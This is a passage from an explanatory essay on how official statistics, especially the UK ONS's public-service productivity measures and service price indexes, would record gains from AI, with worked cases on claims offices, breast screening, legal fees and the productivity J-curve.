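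The ONS has measured its own productivity as the number of statistical bulletins and articles it publishes per full-time employee. An AI tool that let its staff split every publication in two would double that figure. The UK Statistics Authority suggests adding a quality adjustment based on the number of major errors, but does not treat this as a priority.

Cost weights can make this worse, because they give a manager who wants a higher output figure a reason to choose the more expensive version of a service. Kuosmanen and Zhou raise this objection, which holds even though their proposition about total cost does not. The manager of the imaginary surgery would score higher on the index by refusing the AI triage service and giving everyone an appointment.

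### What happened when countries counted

From the late 1960s to the mid-1990s, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published productivity indexes for federal agencies, based on counts of what the agencies produced. It then discontinued the programme, which left the cost-based figures in the national accounts as the main official measure.

In 1998 the UK switched to measuring output directly. The estimated productivity of the services it now counted had risen steadily up to 1997, but then fell by more than 20% in four or five years. The UK Statistics Authority reports that nobody could explain the fall or find other evidence for it. The same estimates fed into GDP, so users began to doubt the national accounts as well.

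Counting activities can produce a fall like this whenever a service grows without adding activities. A school that hires more teachers to make its classes smaller has more inputs but the same number of pupils, so its measured productivity falls. This may or may not explain the British figures, which fell by about 4% to 5% a year, enough to hide a substantial gain from new technology.

At the end of 2003 the head of the statistics office asked the economist Tony Atkinson to review the methods. Atkinson reported in January 2005 that direct measurement was right in principle but flawed in how the UK had carried it out. He recommended adjusting the counts for quality. He also said that any new activity measure should cover the whole range of a service, and that statisticians should test it and examine the productivity figures it implies before publishing it.

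### The pandemic as a test

In spring 2020 schools closed and hospitals cancelled operations in many countries, while most public employees stayed on the payroll. A statistics office that counted lessons and operations would record a collapse in output, while one that counted employees would record almost no fall. Mitchell, Lewis and colleagues (2022) examined the results in *International comparisons of the measurement of non-market output during the COVID-19 pandemic*, as part of the ONS and OECD comparison of national methods.

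In the second quarter of 2020, UK health care output fell by 21.7% and education output by 38.8%. Among the G7 countries, the UK had both the largest rise in government consumption in money terms and the largest fall in volume. Spain, which measured health care and education by the number of people they employed, recorded a rise in the combined output of these services and public administration, despite a high number of excess deaths. In countries that counted activities in both health care and education, the change in this combined output from the end of 2019 ranged from a 1.1% rise to a 24% fall. In the other countries it ranged from a 1.5% rise to an 11.3% fall, and in all but three of them the fall was less than about 5%.

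GDP fell by 9.5 percentage points more in the UK than in Germany that quarter. In a 2023 paper on quality adjustment, the UK Statistics Authority attributes part of the UK's larger fall to its better measurement methods. The evidence for education is mixed. Australia also counted pupils, and its education output rose by 0.2% because they stayed enrolled. The UK's figure fell so far mainly because the ONS reduced the count to allow for how little pupils were learning at home and how much of the teaching their parents did. Most European statistical offices followed Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and treated a remote lesson as an ordinary one. Statisticians will face a similar choice if AI tutors take over part of the school day.

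Mitchell and colleagues concluded that broad comparisons of GDP growth were still sound, because health care output generally fell furthest where the pandemic was worst. Dkhissi, Sacks Ferrari and Zwijnenburg (2025) tested this with more countries and data up to 2023 in *Comparability of economic growth estimates during COVID-19*. They found that the choice of method affected the measured growth of health care, but found no such effect for education or for total economic growth. Their test looked for a pattern across many countries, so the method may still have deepened the UK's fall in one extreme quarter. Their findings suggest that a gain from AI in hospitals would be measured differently in two countries with different methods, and that the difference would be hard to find in their total GDP.

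### What the 2025 review changed

The UK Statistics Authority compared the position in June 2023, before its review, with that in spring 2025. The spending shares in this table are for 2021.

| Service | Share of public service spending | Output in June 2023 | Output since spring 2025 | Quality adjustment since spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 41.5% | Activities | Activities | Yes |
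| Education | 15.8% | Activities | Activities | Yes |
| Defence | 9.0% | Inputs | Inputs | No |
| Adult social care | Nearly 6% | Activities and inputs | Activities and inputs | Yes |
| Policing and immigration | 4.5% | Inputs | Inputs | Under research |
| Courts, prisons, probation and fire services | 3.1% | Activities | Activities | Yes |
| Children's social care | 2.8% | Activities | Activities | Yes |
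| Social security administration | 1.7% | Inputs | Activities | Yes |
| Tax administration | 0.6% | Inputs | Activities | Under research |
| Everything else, including environmental services | About 15% | Inputs | Inputs | No |

The two services that moved from inputs to activities together account for only 2.3% of spending. Nearly 30% of spending still goes to services that the ONS measures by their inputs. Even where the ONS counts activities, it can leave some out. In adult social care in England, it has counted only residential and nursing care since 2015, because the data on home care and delivered meals stopped. If AI helped home carers to visit more people, the activity count would not change.

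Most of the review's effect came from better counting in services that already had activity measures. According to the ONS, the review raised estimated annual productivity growth in education between 2010 and 2019 from 1.9% to 2.1%. For courts, prisons, probation and fire services, the estimate rose from −0.3% to 0.8%, partly because the ONS now counts more kinds of legal aid work. For all public services, it rose from 0.8% to 0.9%. The estimate for 1997 to 2019 stayed at 0.2% a year, close to the 0.3% that the ONS reports for the year to June 2026.

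Social security administration had the largest revision. Its estimated growth between 2010 and 2019 was revised from −0.5% to +1.0% a year, turning a loss of about 4% over the period into a gain of about 9% for the same work. This is probably partly because the old count left out Universal Credit between 2013 and 2016, when claimants were moving to it from older benefits. The new series covers only the Department for Work and Pensions, and leaves out tax credits, child benefit and benefits in Northern Ireland. A British benefits office that behaved like Case 1 or Case 2 could now raise the official figure, but so could another change of method.

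The new series for tax administration begins in 2018. It counts taxpayers for each tax, adjusts the count for the revenue that each tax raises, and covers 89% of spending on the service. Measured productivity rose until 2020 and then declined, mostly because of changes in inputs. In 2020 the tax authority moved staff to pandemic support schemes, which cut the inputs to tax collection, and it later spent more on transformation and compliance. If the extra compliance staff bring in revenue by stopping evasion, the ONS measure doesn't yet count that work as output. It would also leave out the work of an AI system that found unpaid tax, but a system that processed ordinary tax returns with fewer people could raise measured productivity.

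## Adjusting output for quality

In Case 3, the hypothetical claims office cuts its mistakes from 10% of decisions to 1%, but an activity count shows no gain. Atkinson's 2005 review recommended adjusting output for such changes in quality, on the grounds that national accounts exist to measure value.

Much of the improvement that follows a public service has other causes. Life expectancy has risen in most countries, and hospitals have helped, but the UK Statistics Authority attributes most of the rise to factors such as better diets, less smoking and healthier surroundings. It also cites evidence that schools account for only about 30% of pupils' achievement, once family and natural ability are taken into account. Atkinson's rule was therefore to credit a service only with the difference between the actual outcome and what it would have been without the service.

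### The claims office with a quality factor

Statisticians apply this rule by multiplying the activity count by a quality factor:

quality-adjusted output index = activity index × quality factor

The factor is the quality of an activity in the current year divided by its quality in the base year. A service with several kinds of activity has a separate factor, g, for each, and the index becomes

Σc₀q₁g / Σc₀q₀

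where c₀, q₀ and q₁ have the same meanings as in the plain activity index.

In the claims office, the natural measure of quality is the share of decisions that are correct. In Case 3 this share rises from 90% to 99%, so the quality factor is 99 / 90 = 1.10. The office still makes 100,000 decisions, so its output is 100,000 × £40 × 1.10, or £4.4 million. With the same 100 caseworkers, productivity rises by 10%. The money value stays at £4.0 million because the factor applies only to volume, so the implied price of a decision falls by about 9%. If the office also pays £0.2 million for the AI licence, productivity rises by about 5%, but would fall by about 5% if output were measured by a plain activity count.

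The size of the gain depends on how the statistician defines quality. If halving the error rate counts as doubling quality, an office that cuts its errors from 10% to 1% appears to produce ten times as much as before. The ONS had the same problem with prison escapes, which are so rare that one or two more can double the number. It therefore measures them against a fixed baseline of 0.05% of the prison population.

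A real benefits agency that behaved like Case 3 could now show a gain. Since spring 2025 the ONS has adjusted the output of social security administration using the Department for Work and Pensions' own estimates of fraud and error. Those estimates could also change because benefit rules become simpler or claimants cheat less, and under Atkinson's rule neither should count as the agency's output.

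The table shows the four cases under all three methods, excluding the cost of the AI licence. Each cell gives the change in measured output, followed by the change in productivity.

| | Output equals inputs | Activity count | Activity count with quality factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: fewer staff | −20%, 0% | 0%, +25% | 0%, +25% |
| Case 2: more decisions | 0%, 0% | +25%, +25% | +25%, +25% |
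| Case 3: fewer mistakes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | +10%, +10% |
| Case 4: unrecorded help | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Case 4 shows no gain under any method, because the telephone help changes neither the number of decisions nor the share that are correct. Statisticians could measure part of the benefit by surveying claimants and including their satisfaction in the factor, as the ONS does with patients.

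### Factors in use for hospitals, care and courts

To adjust hospital output for quality, the ONS uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less than one. Researchers at the University of York supply data on how many patients survive the period just after an operation, how much the operation improves their health on average, and how many years they can expect to benefit. A 1% rise in the QALYs gained per operation counts as 1% more output. The ONS also uses patient surveys and, for family doctors, practice records of how well patients are managing conditions such as asthma and diabetes.

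Some improvements that matter a great deal to patients barely affect this factor. If an AI scheduling system cuts the wait for a hip operation from six months to three for a patient who can expect to live another 20 years, the factor rises by between 1% and 2%, because the patient gains three months of better health out of nearly 20 years. The UK Statistics Authority calls the effect of waiting times trivial, and has suggested research into whether long waits also make patients' health worse.

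The quality adjustment for adult social care may be the most careful attempt to isolate a service's own contribution. The ONS uses a yearly survey that asks people in England how well their care meets their needs in eight areas, including food, safety, dignity and social contact. It weights the areas by how much each matters to quality of life, using a separate survey of people who receive care at home. It then removes the effect of things carers can't control, such as the person's age and health. If an AI tool gave carers more time with each person, the answers might improve, and the ONS could count the improvement as output.

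Quality factors can also lower measured output. For criminal courts, prisons and probation, the ONS combines reoffending, the time that criminal cases take, escapes, and the rate of assaults, self-harm and deaths in prison into one quality factor. According to the UK Statistics Authority's 2023 paper, this factor had been negative throughout the period since 2010. The adjustment therefore made these services look less productive.

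Since spring 2025, the quality factor for criminal courts has given 60% of the weight to timeliness and 40% to reoffending. If an AI system for scheduling hearings improved the timeliness measure by 10%, the courts' measured output would rise by about 6% even if they heard the same number of cases. As the UK Statistics Authority described it in 2023, the timeliness measure did not account for whether suspects and victims were treated fairly, or for the extra preparation that complicated cases need. A system that hurried cases through court would therefore produce the same measured gain.

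### Exam results and the dispute over grade inflation

Exam results are the main measure of quality in schools. The ONS multiplies the number of pupils by an index of their grades, so 1% better grades raise measured output as much as 1% more pupils. This adjustment raised measured education output by 25% between 1997 and 2019, or about 1% a year.

Grades can rise because pupils learn more or because examiners award higher grades for the same work (grade inflation). The UK Statistics Authority reports that the number of pupils getting the highest grades increased from 1997 to 2010 and grew much more slowly from 2012 to 2024. The published figures therefore suggested that schools improved faster under the Labour governments before 2010 than under the Conservative-led ones that followed. The Authority considers that interpretation unhelpful because it ignores a change in grading policy. A 2011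 law gave Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, new powers to keep standards comparable over time. The Authority did not try to determine in its review how much of the earlier rise was real learning.

AI adds new ways for grades and learning to diverge. Pupils might use a chatbot to write coursework that counts towards their grade, or an AI revision tool might teach them only how to score marks on likely questions. If grades rose by 5% as a result, measured education output would rise by 5% even though pupils had learned no more. Grades may also rise because of learning that schools did not provide. If parents pay for an AI tutor at home, pupils learn more, but the ONS would credit the school. Watson and colleagues warn that quality adjustment inflates measured productivity when statisticians cannot separate the service's contribution from other influences.

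Ofqual's rules limit this risk, but they could also hide a real gain. Examiners set grade boundaries using statistical evidence, including pupils' earlier results at primary school, and expect the spread of grades to change little from year to year. If AI tutors helped pupils in every secondary school learn 5% more, examiners without independent evidence of the improvement might raise the boundaries. Grades would then stay roughly the same, and the ONS would record no change in quality.

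One source of independent evidence is the National Reference Test, a short English and maths exam that Ofqual commissions. Pupils at 300 secondary schools in England take it each year, shortly before their main exams at 16, and statisticians compare their performance with results from 2017. The ONS used the test to fill the gap in exam data during the pandemic, partly because it avoids the argument about grade inflation. The test would be a better guide than grades to AI's effect on learning, though it covers only two subjects and one country, England.

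Quality adjustment could also record a gain in the wrong years. The ONS treats a grade at 16 as the product of several years' teaching, and the UK Statistics Authority's review recommended dividing the credit equally among the five years of secondary school. If schools gave an AI revision tool only to pupils in their final year, and those pupils' results improved, only a fifth of the improvement would appear in that year under that method. The rest would be credited to the four years before the pupils had the tool.

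### A worked case: AI in breast screening

The evidence for AI in breast screening is among the strongest for any use of AI in a public service. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial that began in April 2021 randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard method or to one in which an AI system sorted the mammograms into those read by one radiologist and those read by two. The system also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

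Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. They count a cancer as missed if it was found between screenings or within two years of a woman's last screening. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The cancer news site ecancer reported in January 2026 that the trial's interim results had also shown 44% less reading work for radiologists.

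To see how statisticians would record this, suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year for £6 million, of which reading the images costs £1.5 million. A 44% cut in reading work saves £0.66 million, or 11% of the programme's cost, if we ignore the price of the AI system and assume the programme employs radiologists for fewer hours.

Under the output-equals-inputs convention, measured output falls by 11% and productivity does not change. If output is instead measured by the number of women screened, it stays at 100,000 and productivity rises by 12%. If that count is also adjusted for quality, using the share of cancers found (80.5 / 73.8 ≈ 1.09), output rises by 9% and productivity by 23%.

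The ONS would record something close to the middle result. It counts breast screening in England at its ordinary cost, and the UK Statistics Authority describes no quality factor for it. A saving in radiologists' time could therefore appear in the figures, but the extra cancers found would not.

A quality adjustment that gave full credit for every extra cancer found would probably overstate the benefit. The trial's figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4. But cancers discovered after a clear result fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, from 1.76 to 1.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced more than two years later, and finding those early could save lives. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have done harm, in which case the women had treatment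 they did not need. AI-supported screening also missed fewer large or invasive cancers, which is encouraging, but the trial has not yet shown how many lives the method saves.

Any increase in lifespan would raise the health index slowly, if at all. A woman whose tumour is found early may need a smaller operation, which carries a lower cost weight, so her treatment could add less to measured output than a more difficult operation on a tumour found late. The hospital factor includes survival just after an operation, but very few women die from breast surgery, so earlier detection would hardly change that rate. The figure for the average health gain from each operation comes partly from research studies, and it would change only after researchers had followed the women for years and the ONS had adopted their results. The factor also uses national life tables, but the improvement would appear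 there over decades, mixed with every other reason why people live longer.

Valuing prevention by the cost it avoids, as the UK Statistics Authority has proposed, would count some of the gain sooner. Suppose a cancer found after a clear screening result costs £20,000 more to treat than one found by screening. A fall of 0.21 such cancers per 1,000 women would be worth about £4 for each woman screened, on top of an average cost of £60. The £4 covers only the hospital's savings, not the value of a longer life.

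### The dispute over the rules

A quality gain can appear in GDP only if national accounting rules allow it. The 2008 SNA recommends adjusting activity counts for quality and suggests that statisticians do this by looking at a service's effect on outcomes. ESA 2010, which the UK still follows after leaving the European Union, allows such adjustments only in supplementary tables, not in the main accounts.

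ESA 2010 gives two reasons for the ban. One is that nobody has agreed on what counts as a better outcome. For example, statisticians would have to decide whether a treatment that gives a patient one more year in good health is better than one that gives two more in poor health. The other is that growth would be harder to compare across countries if each chose its own measures of quality, because a difference between two countries might come only from that choice.

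The EU budget is a weak reason for the ban. The UK Statistics Authority traces the ban to members' budget contributions, which depend on national income, so governments want every country to follow the same method. But the contributions depend on income in current prices, and a quality factor changes only volumes.

Foxton, Grice and colleagues replied to the argument about comparability in a 2019 paper, which the UK Statistics Authority quotes with approval. They say a shared method does not make results comparable if it leaves out something that differs between countries. Suppose two countries each treat 2% more patients, and the quality of treatment rises by 2% in one and falls by 1% in the other. Adjusted for quality, output grows by about 4% in the first country and 1% in the second, but under ESA 2010 both would report 2%.

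The reply is right in principle, but it depends on statisticians measuring quality well. If the first country's 2% came from more generous exam grades, the adjustment would show a difference that didn't exist. Countries also vary widely in how they adjust for quality. Watson and colleagues report that Denmark adjusts for the quality of treatment for only a limited set of illnesses, that the Netherlands often divides cases into categories without measuring outcomes, and that New Zealand's adjustment for schools depends largely on international test scores for one narrow age group. An AI system that improved treatment equally in Britain and Denmark would probably add more to Britain's measured output.

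In July 2023 the UK's National Statistician, who heads the official statistics system, accepted advice to put quality adjustments into the national accounts. The ONS plans to do this as part of its move to the 2025 SNA. According to UK Statistics Authority minutes from January 2026, the ONS expects to introduce the adjustments in three sets, in 2027, 2028 and 2029, and to finish by 2030. It will introduce each set only after completing and testing the estimates. Until it does, a gain like Case 3 cannot appear in GDP.

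Other countries may follow. At the same meeting, the economist Paul Schreyer said that the OECD and Eurostat were both keen to follow the UK and Australia, which also adjusts for quality, although Eurostat's rules currently forbid it. The new SNA may not settle the matter, though. At a UK Statistics Authority meeting in April 2025, one adviser read the SNA's guidance on non-market output as an instruction to infer output from inputs, and recommended that the UK depart from it.

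Heys (2025), in *New Measures of Public Service Productivity*, estimates that the review's new methods would have raised measured growth in British public sector output by about 0.5 percentage points a year since 1997, and GDP growth by 0.1 points a year. The effect on GDP is smaller because public services make up only about a fifth of it. Over 25 years, the extra growth would add up to about 2.5% of GDP. Heys also sees the result as a challenge to the assumption, drawn from Baumol's cost disease, that public services cannot raise their productivity.

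The estimate covers all the review's methods, so some of the extra growth may come from better counting. A substantial part probably depends on exam results. If the grade adjustment adds about 1% a year to education output, and education accounts for 15.8% of public service spending, the adjustment contributes about 0.16 of the extra 0.5 points, or nearly a third. Grade inflation makes this part the most doubtful. Heys also has a stake in the debate, having co-written both the 2019 reply to ESA 2010 and the paper that proposed the change to the UK accounts. Economists outside the ONS should therefore test the estimate, although Heys's involvement does not make it wrong.

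### Asking people what a service is worth

Even with quality factors, the weights are still based on cost. In Case 3, a correct decision counts for more than a wrong one, but the starting value of a decision is the £40 it cost to make. Diewert's first choice, which Kuosmanen and Zhou also prefer, is to base the weights on what people would be willing to pay instead.

Researchers can use surveys to estimate how much people value better quality. A survey might describe two versions of a service, one of which is faster or more accurate but costs more in tax, and ask people which they would choose. Researchers can also look at how much more people pay for a house near a good school, or what a private clinic charges for the same scan. Surveys can cover almost any service, but people who will never receive a bill may answer carelessly, and a small change in wording can alter the result. Observed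 choices involve real money, but the people who make them are often richer than the average user of the public service, and some services, such as national defence, have no private version.

Both methods must also value output the way the rest of GDP does. If a customer would pay up to £5 for a loaf that sells for £2, GDP includes only the £2. Public services would therefore look too large if statisticians valued them at the most that people would pay and everything else at market prices. Diewert's version avoids this by using the price of one more unit.

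A claims office's output is also hard to value by what claimants would pay for it. Someone entitled to £5,000 in benefits might pay nearly £5,000 for a correct decision, but most of that sum is a payment from taxpayers to the claimant, which the office did not produce. The UK Statistics Authority therefore accepts the value of benefit payments as a way to weight different kinds of claim, but not as a measure of output.

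For AI, the main advantage of using willingness to pay is that statisticians can count a benefit before it arrives. Someone who buys a safer car pays for the expected benefit at purchase, and GDP counts it then. Statisticians could treat breast screening the same way. They could take the extra years of healthy life that a trial leads doctors to expect, multiply them by what people say they would pay for such a year, and add the result to output in the year of the screening. The trial in Sweden does not yet provide an estimate of those extra years.

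The ONS already uses parts of this approach by weighting the eight areas of adult social care according to what people who receive care say matters to them. The 2025 review recommended that the weights within quality factors reflect society's preferences as objectively as possible. It left for further research whether such weights could also replace cost in the activity count.

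## Services that are sold: price indexes, free AI tools and uncounted investment

Most of the claims office's difficulties don't arise when a service is sold, because buyers have shown what they will pay for it. But to adjust revenue for price changes, statisticians need the price of the same service in two periods, and lawyers, accountants and consultants rarely sell exactly the same service twice.

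Suppose a law firm charges £1,000 for a contract that takes its lawyers 10 hours, or £100 an hour. It then adopts an AI system that drafts the text, and the same contract takes 5 hours. The firm might leave its fee at £1,000 and keep the saving as profit, or competition might push the fee down to £500. Either way, the client gets the same contract for half the hours of lawyers' work, so labour productivity has doubled.

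Whether the statistics show this depends on what the statistician treats as the price. It could be the price of a contract, or the price of an hour of legal work, which is the firm's revenue divided by the hours its lawyers worked.

| | Fee stays at £1,000 | Fee falls to £500 |
|---|---|---|
| Index of the price per contract | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Output with that index | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Change in labour productivity | +100% | +100% |
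| Index of the price per hour | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Output with that index | £500 | £500 |
| Change in labour productivity | 0% | 0% |

With the hourly index, measured output halves along with hours, whatever happens to the fee. This is the same result as under the output-equals-inputs convention, even though the firm has customers, prices and profits. If the fee stays at £1,000, the hourly index also shows legal prices doubling, although clients pay the same as before.

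The effect on GDP depends on who buys the contract. For example, a bakery might have sales of £10,000 and buy nothing except a £1,000 contract from a law firm. The law firm's output is then £1,000 and the bakery's value added is £9,000. If the fee falls to £500 once the firm uses the AI system, and the statistician uses the hourly index for both businesses, the law firm's output falls to £500 and the bakery's value added rises to £9,500. The total is £10,000 in both years, so the only error is that the accounts credit the lawyers' gain to the bakery. The error affects GDP when the buyer is a public body, a foreign customer or a household, such as one paying for a will or a divorce.

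### Services priced by the hour

The *Eurostat-OECD Methodological Guide for Developing Producer Price Indices for Services* (2014) is the main international guidance. It covers hourly-rate methods for law, accounting, engineering and management consultancy, where firms often bill by the hour and can take the figures straight from their accounts. Some statistics offices instead multiply wages by the ratio of revenue to wages, which gives much the same answer.

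Eurostat and OECD acknowledge that deflating revenue by hourly rates yields a count of hours. Measured productivity changes only when the mix of staff changes, and sometimes it moves in the wrong direction. Suppose the £1,000 contract used to take 4 hours of a partner's time at £175 an hour and 6 hours of a junior's at £50. With the AI system, the junior can do the whole job in 10 hours, and the fee falls to £500. Neither person's rate has changed, so the price index stays at 1.00 and measured output halves. The firm still works 10 hours, so its measured labour productivity falls by 50%, although the client gets the same contract.

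The measured gain also depends on which hourly rate the index uses. If the law firm charges a fixed £1,000 while its list rate is still £100 an hour, an index of list rates stays at 1.00 and, by luck, the whole gain appears. Eurostat and OECD advise statisticians to scale list rates to the revenue that firms actually earn. This is generally sound, but here it would raise the rate to £200 and remove the measured gain.

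When the guide came out, countries measured the prices of legal services in widely different ways. Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands surveyed lawyers' hourly rates. In France, hourly rates and revenue per hour made up 81% of the index for lawyers, and the prices of particular services made up the rest. American statisticians asked firms to reprice a past project at current hourly rates, with the hours held fixed, but collected prices directly for standard products such as wills. An AI system that drafted wills could therefore raise measured output in the United States, but one that halved the work on a lawsuit could not, because the index would still assume the old hours.

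Germany had an official scale of fees for much legal work, which set the price as a share of the sum in dispute. If lawyers needed half the hours for a case and the scale did not change, revenue and the price index would stay the same, and the gain would appear in the statistics as a doubling of output per hour.

A better method for unusual services is model pricing, in which a firm estimates each quarter what it would charge for a fixed job. Eurostat and OECD give the example of a project that used to need 1,000 hours of engineers' time and now needs 930. At unchanged hourly rates and margins, the price falls by 7%, and the saving enters the figures as higher output. The method depends on the firm redoing the estimate, but a busy manager may send back last quarter's price, so British statisticians telephoned firms whose answers had not changed for several quarters. They also asked law firms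 each quarter whether productivity had changed, which lawyers may struggle to answer, according to the guide.

For accounting, Eurostat and OECD reject hourly rates as best practice because software had already changed the work so much. They prefer Canada's method, which tracks the fee one client pays for the same job, such as a yearly audit. But the client's business changes too, so the accountant has to estimate, usually from the hours worked, how much of any price change reflects a bigger or smaller job. An accountant whose AI system cut an audit from 10 hours to 5 might therefore report that the client had received less service. If the five missing hours were valued at the old £100 each, an unchanged £1,000 fee would be recorded as a 50% price rise.

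According to the guide's chapter on law, information technology had not fundamentally changed the relation between lawyers' work and its results, and increasingly complicated legislation might cancel any gain. That view was reasonable in 2014, before language models could draft contracts, but it is a poor basis for a price index now.

Statistics offices have since revised some of these methods. The ONS, which uses service price indexes to deflate UK GDP, updated its description of them in October 2025. It says the indexes still do not cover every service industry, and it generally relies on firms to separate a change in price from a change in the service. The draft agenda for the September 2026 meeting of the Voorburg Group, an international forum for service statisticians, includes a revision of the producer price manual and guidance on what to use where no service price index exists.

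### Better service at the same price

Even an index of the price per contract does not capture improvements in quality. If the AI system also catches clauses that would have cost the client money, and the fee stays at £1,000, measured output does not change. Case 3 in the claims office has the same problem, but here a statistician could in principle correct for quality by adjusting the price index instead of the activity count.

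Price indexes for software are often too broad, or too slow to change, to capture improvements in quality. Brookings' *Counting AI*, a proposal for better US statistics, discusses companies that add AI features to an existing program without raising its price. If a program costs £10 a month and the new features are worth £2, its price per unit of quality has fallen by about 17% (10 / 12 ≈ 0.83), and real output should rise by 20%. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, add that many AI systems improve through use and user feedback while their price stays the same.

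Often the price does rise. Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis of software companies that charged more after adding AI. Intuit, for example, raised the price of its QuickBooks accounting software by 45% in August 2025. According to Goldman, US inflation figures count the whole of such increases as inflation, with no allowance for the added features. If the features made QuickBooks 20% better, the true price increase was about 21% (1.45 / 1.20 ≈ 1.21), and the output of companies that sell such software is growing faster than the accounts show.

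The 20% is hard to estimate. A customer whose records are all in one program may pay for features he never uses because moving the records to another program would cost more. For him the whole 45% is inflation, and a statistician who accepted the seller's valuation of the new features would overstate output by counting features that customers did not want. Trials of how much time the features save would be better evidence, but they take too long for a monthly price index.

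### Free AI tools

Many people pay nothing for AI. Coyle and Poquiz report that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to the standard paid version of ChatGPT and an estimated 400 million weekly users. They put the paying share at around 3%, although their figures work out to nearly 4%. Users who don't pay add nothing directly to household consumption in GDP.

The cost of serving users of free AI tools can still affect the national accounts. If paying customers cover the cost, it is part of what they spend. If investors cover it, the provider buys computing power without a matching sale, so its value added falls.

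Coyle and Poquiz list three ways to count free services. Statisticians could record what the service costs to provide, ask people in experiments what they would need to be paid to give it up, or apply the price of the paid version. The last is the easiest to try. The standard subscription cost $20 a month in 2025, so at that price the 384.5 million free users would have received about $92 billion of service a year. That is surely too much, since nearly all of them could have bought the better paid version and did not. Even so, it is less than 0.1% of world GDP.

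Free tools matter more at work, where the gain can appear in the accounts even though the tool has no price. If a free chatbot helps a baker sell more bread with the same staff, the gain appears in the bakery's output, not the AI company's. At home, free tools can lower GDP. Someone who writes a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a solicitor still gets the document, but GDP is lower because the solicitor loses a fee. Hulten and Nakamura described this kind of change as output-saving.

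### AI that firms buy

Coyle and Poquiz say that statistics offices do not collect data on which AI services firms buy, and that existing surveys combine them with other software services. Some AI is built into tools that firms already used, such as search engines and office programs, and nobody records it separately. The 2025 SNA makes AI a distinct type of software, but statisticians will have no figures for it until they ask firms.

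The US accounts also have no line for AI, as BEA economists Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. They had to use surveys instead, where a quarter of companies in 2022 did not know whether they used AI.

Surveys of adoption are more common, but most record only whether a firm uses AI, so a firm where one employee tried a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its claims department around AI. Two British surveys, for 2023 and 2024, found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI. Brookings cites a US Census survey from December 2025 in which about 18% of firms had used it in the previous two weeks.

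The missing data distort explanations of productivity more than the overall productivity figures. Suppose an insurer spends £1 million on AI and settles more claims with the same staff. If its output is well measured, labour productivity rises however the £1 million is classified. If the AI was free, or the surveys missed the purchase, the inputs look too small and the gain appears as total factor productivity, which Highfill and Samuels describe as the residual where mismeasured inputs and outputs end up. The accounts then show that the insurer has improved but not that AI was the reason. Coyle and Poquiz compare this with the steam engine. Input-output tables, had they existed in the industrial revolution, would have recorded more engines and more cotton but not the factory system that connected them.

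### The productivity J-curve

Productivity statistics also miss much of what a firm builds for itself. A firm that adopts AI usually has to retrain staff, reorganise work and prepare its data before it gains much. This work creates something that lasts, as building a factory does, but accountants mostly treat it as a running cost. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson worked out in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) that measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms are making the investment and too high when they start to benefit from it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

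Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce £10 million of services a year, or £100,000 each. For two years it has ten of them reorganise its work around AI. In the third year they return to serving customers, and the new way of working raises sales to £11 million.

| | Staff serving customers | Sales | Measured output per employee | Output per employee, counting the investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
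| Before | 100 | £10.0m | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Years 1 and 2 | 90 | £9.0m | £90,000 | £100,000 |
| Year 3 | 100 | £11.0m | £110,000 | £110,000 |

The last column values the ten employees' reorganising work at the £1 million a year they would otherwise have produced. On that basis, productivity never fell, and it rose by 10% in the third year. The official figures would show a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 22% (110 / 90 ≈ 1.22).

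By the third year, the level of output per employee is measured correctly, but total factor productivity is not, because the accounts omit an asset that cost the firm £2 million to create. If renting a comparable asset would cost £0.5 million a year, and the firm's other inputs cost £10 million, its inputs have grown by 5%. Total factor productivity has therefore risen by about 5% since the start, but the accounts would show a rise of 10%.

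Changes in this kind of investment distort measured productivity growth. If the firm kept ten people on such work every year, its measured output per employee would always be too low but would grow at about the right rate. So the J-curve matters most when a technology is spreading quickly, as AI is now.

How much of this spending the national accounts miss is debatable. Brookings says that firms expense most of their spending on building models, preparing data and writing prompt libraries. But BEA has counted software as investment since 1999, including programs that firms write for themselves, and the 2025 SNA recommends recording data as an asset. The investment figures should therefore already include at least part of the AI systems that firms build themselves. They are much less likely to include staff retraining, new procedures or the managers' time spent on both.

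Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level, after adjusting for the uncounted investment that went with earlier computer hardware and software. They inferred that investment from companies' stock market valuations, reasoning that investors pay for assets that accountants leave out. Share prices also rise when a company gains market power or investors are too optimistic, so the estimate could be too high.

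The J-curve can also be used to excuse a bad investment. A company whose productivity falls after it buys AI may be in the early part of the curve, or it may have bought a system that doesn't work, and its figures for those years would look the same either way. Evidence from inside the company would help to tell the two apart, such as whether teams that have finished reorganising now do better than teams that have not started.

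### The slowdown after 2004

Economists have argued over hidden technological gains before. US labour productivity grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by about 1.3% a year over the next decade. Smartphones, search engines and social media were spreading during that slower decade, so some economists suspected that the statistics were missing their benefits and overstating the slowdown.

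David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested whether measurement error explains the US productivity slowdown after 2004 in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). Measurement error existed before 2004 too, so it can explain the slowdown only if it grew. They found that official prices for computer hardware had understated its improvement in both periods, but that the United States made more of its own hardware in the earlier one, so the missing output was larger then. Correcting the error made the slowdown in labour productivity larger. They treated the benefits of free services such as Google and Facebook mainly as real gains in people's unpaid time, outside market production, and estimated that these gains were too small to make up for the lost growth.

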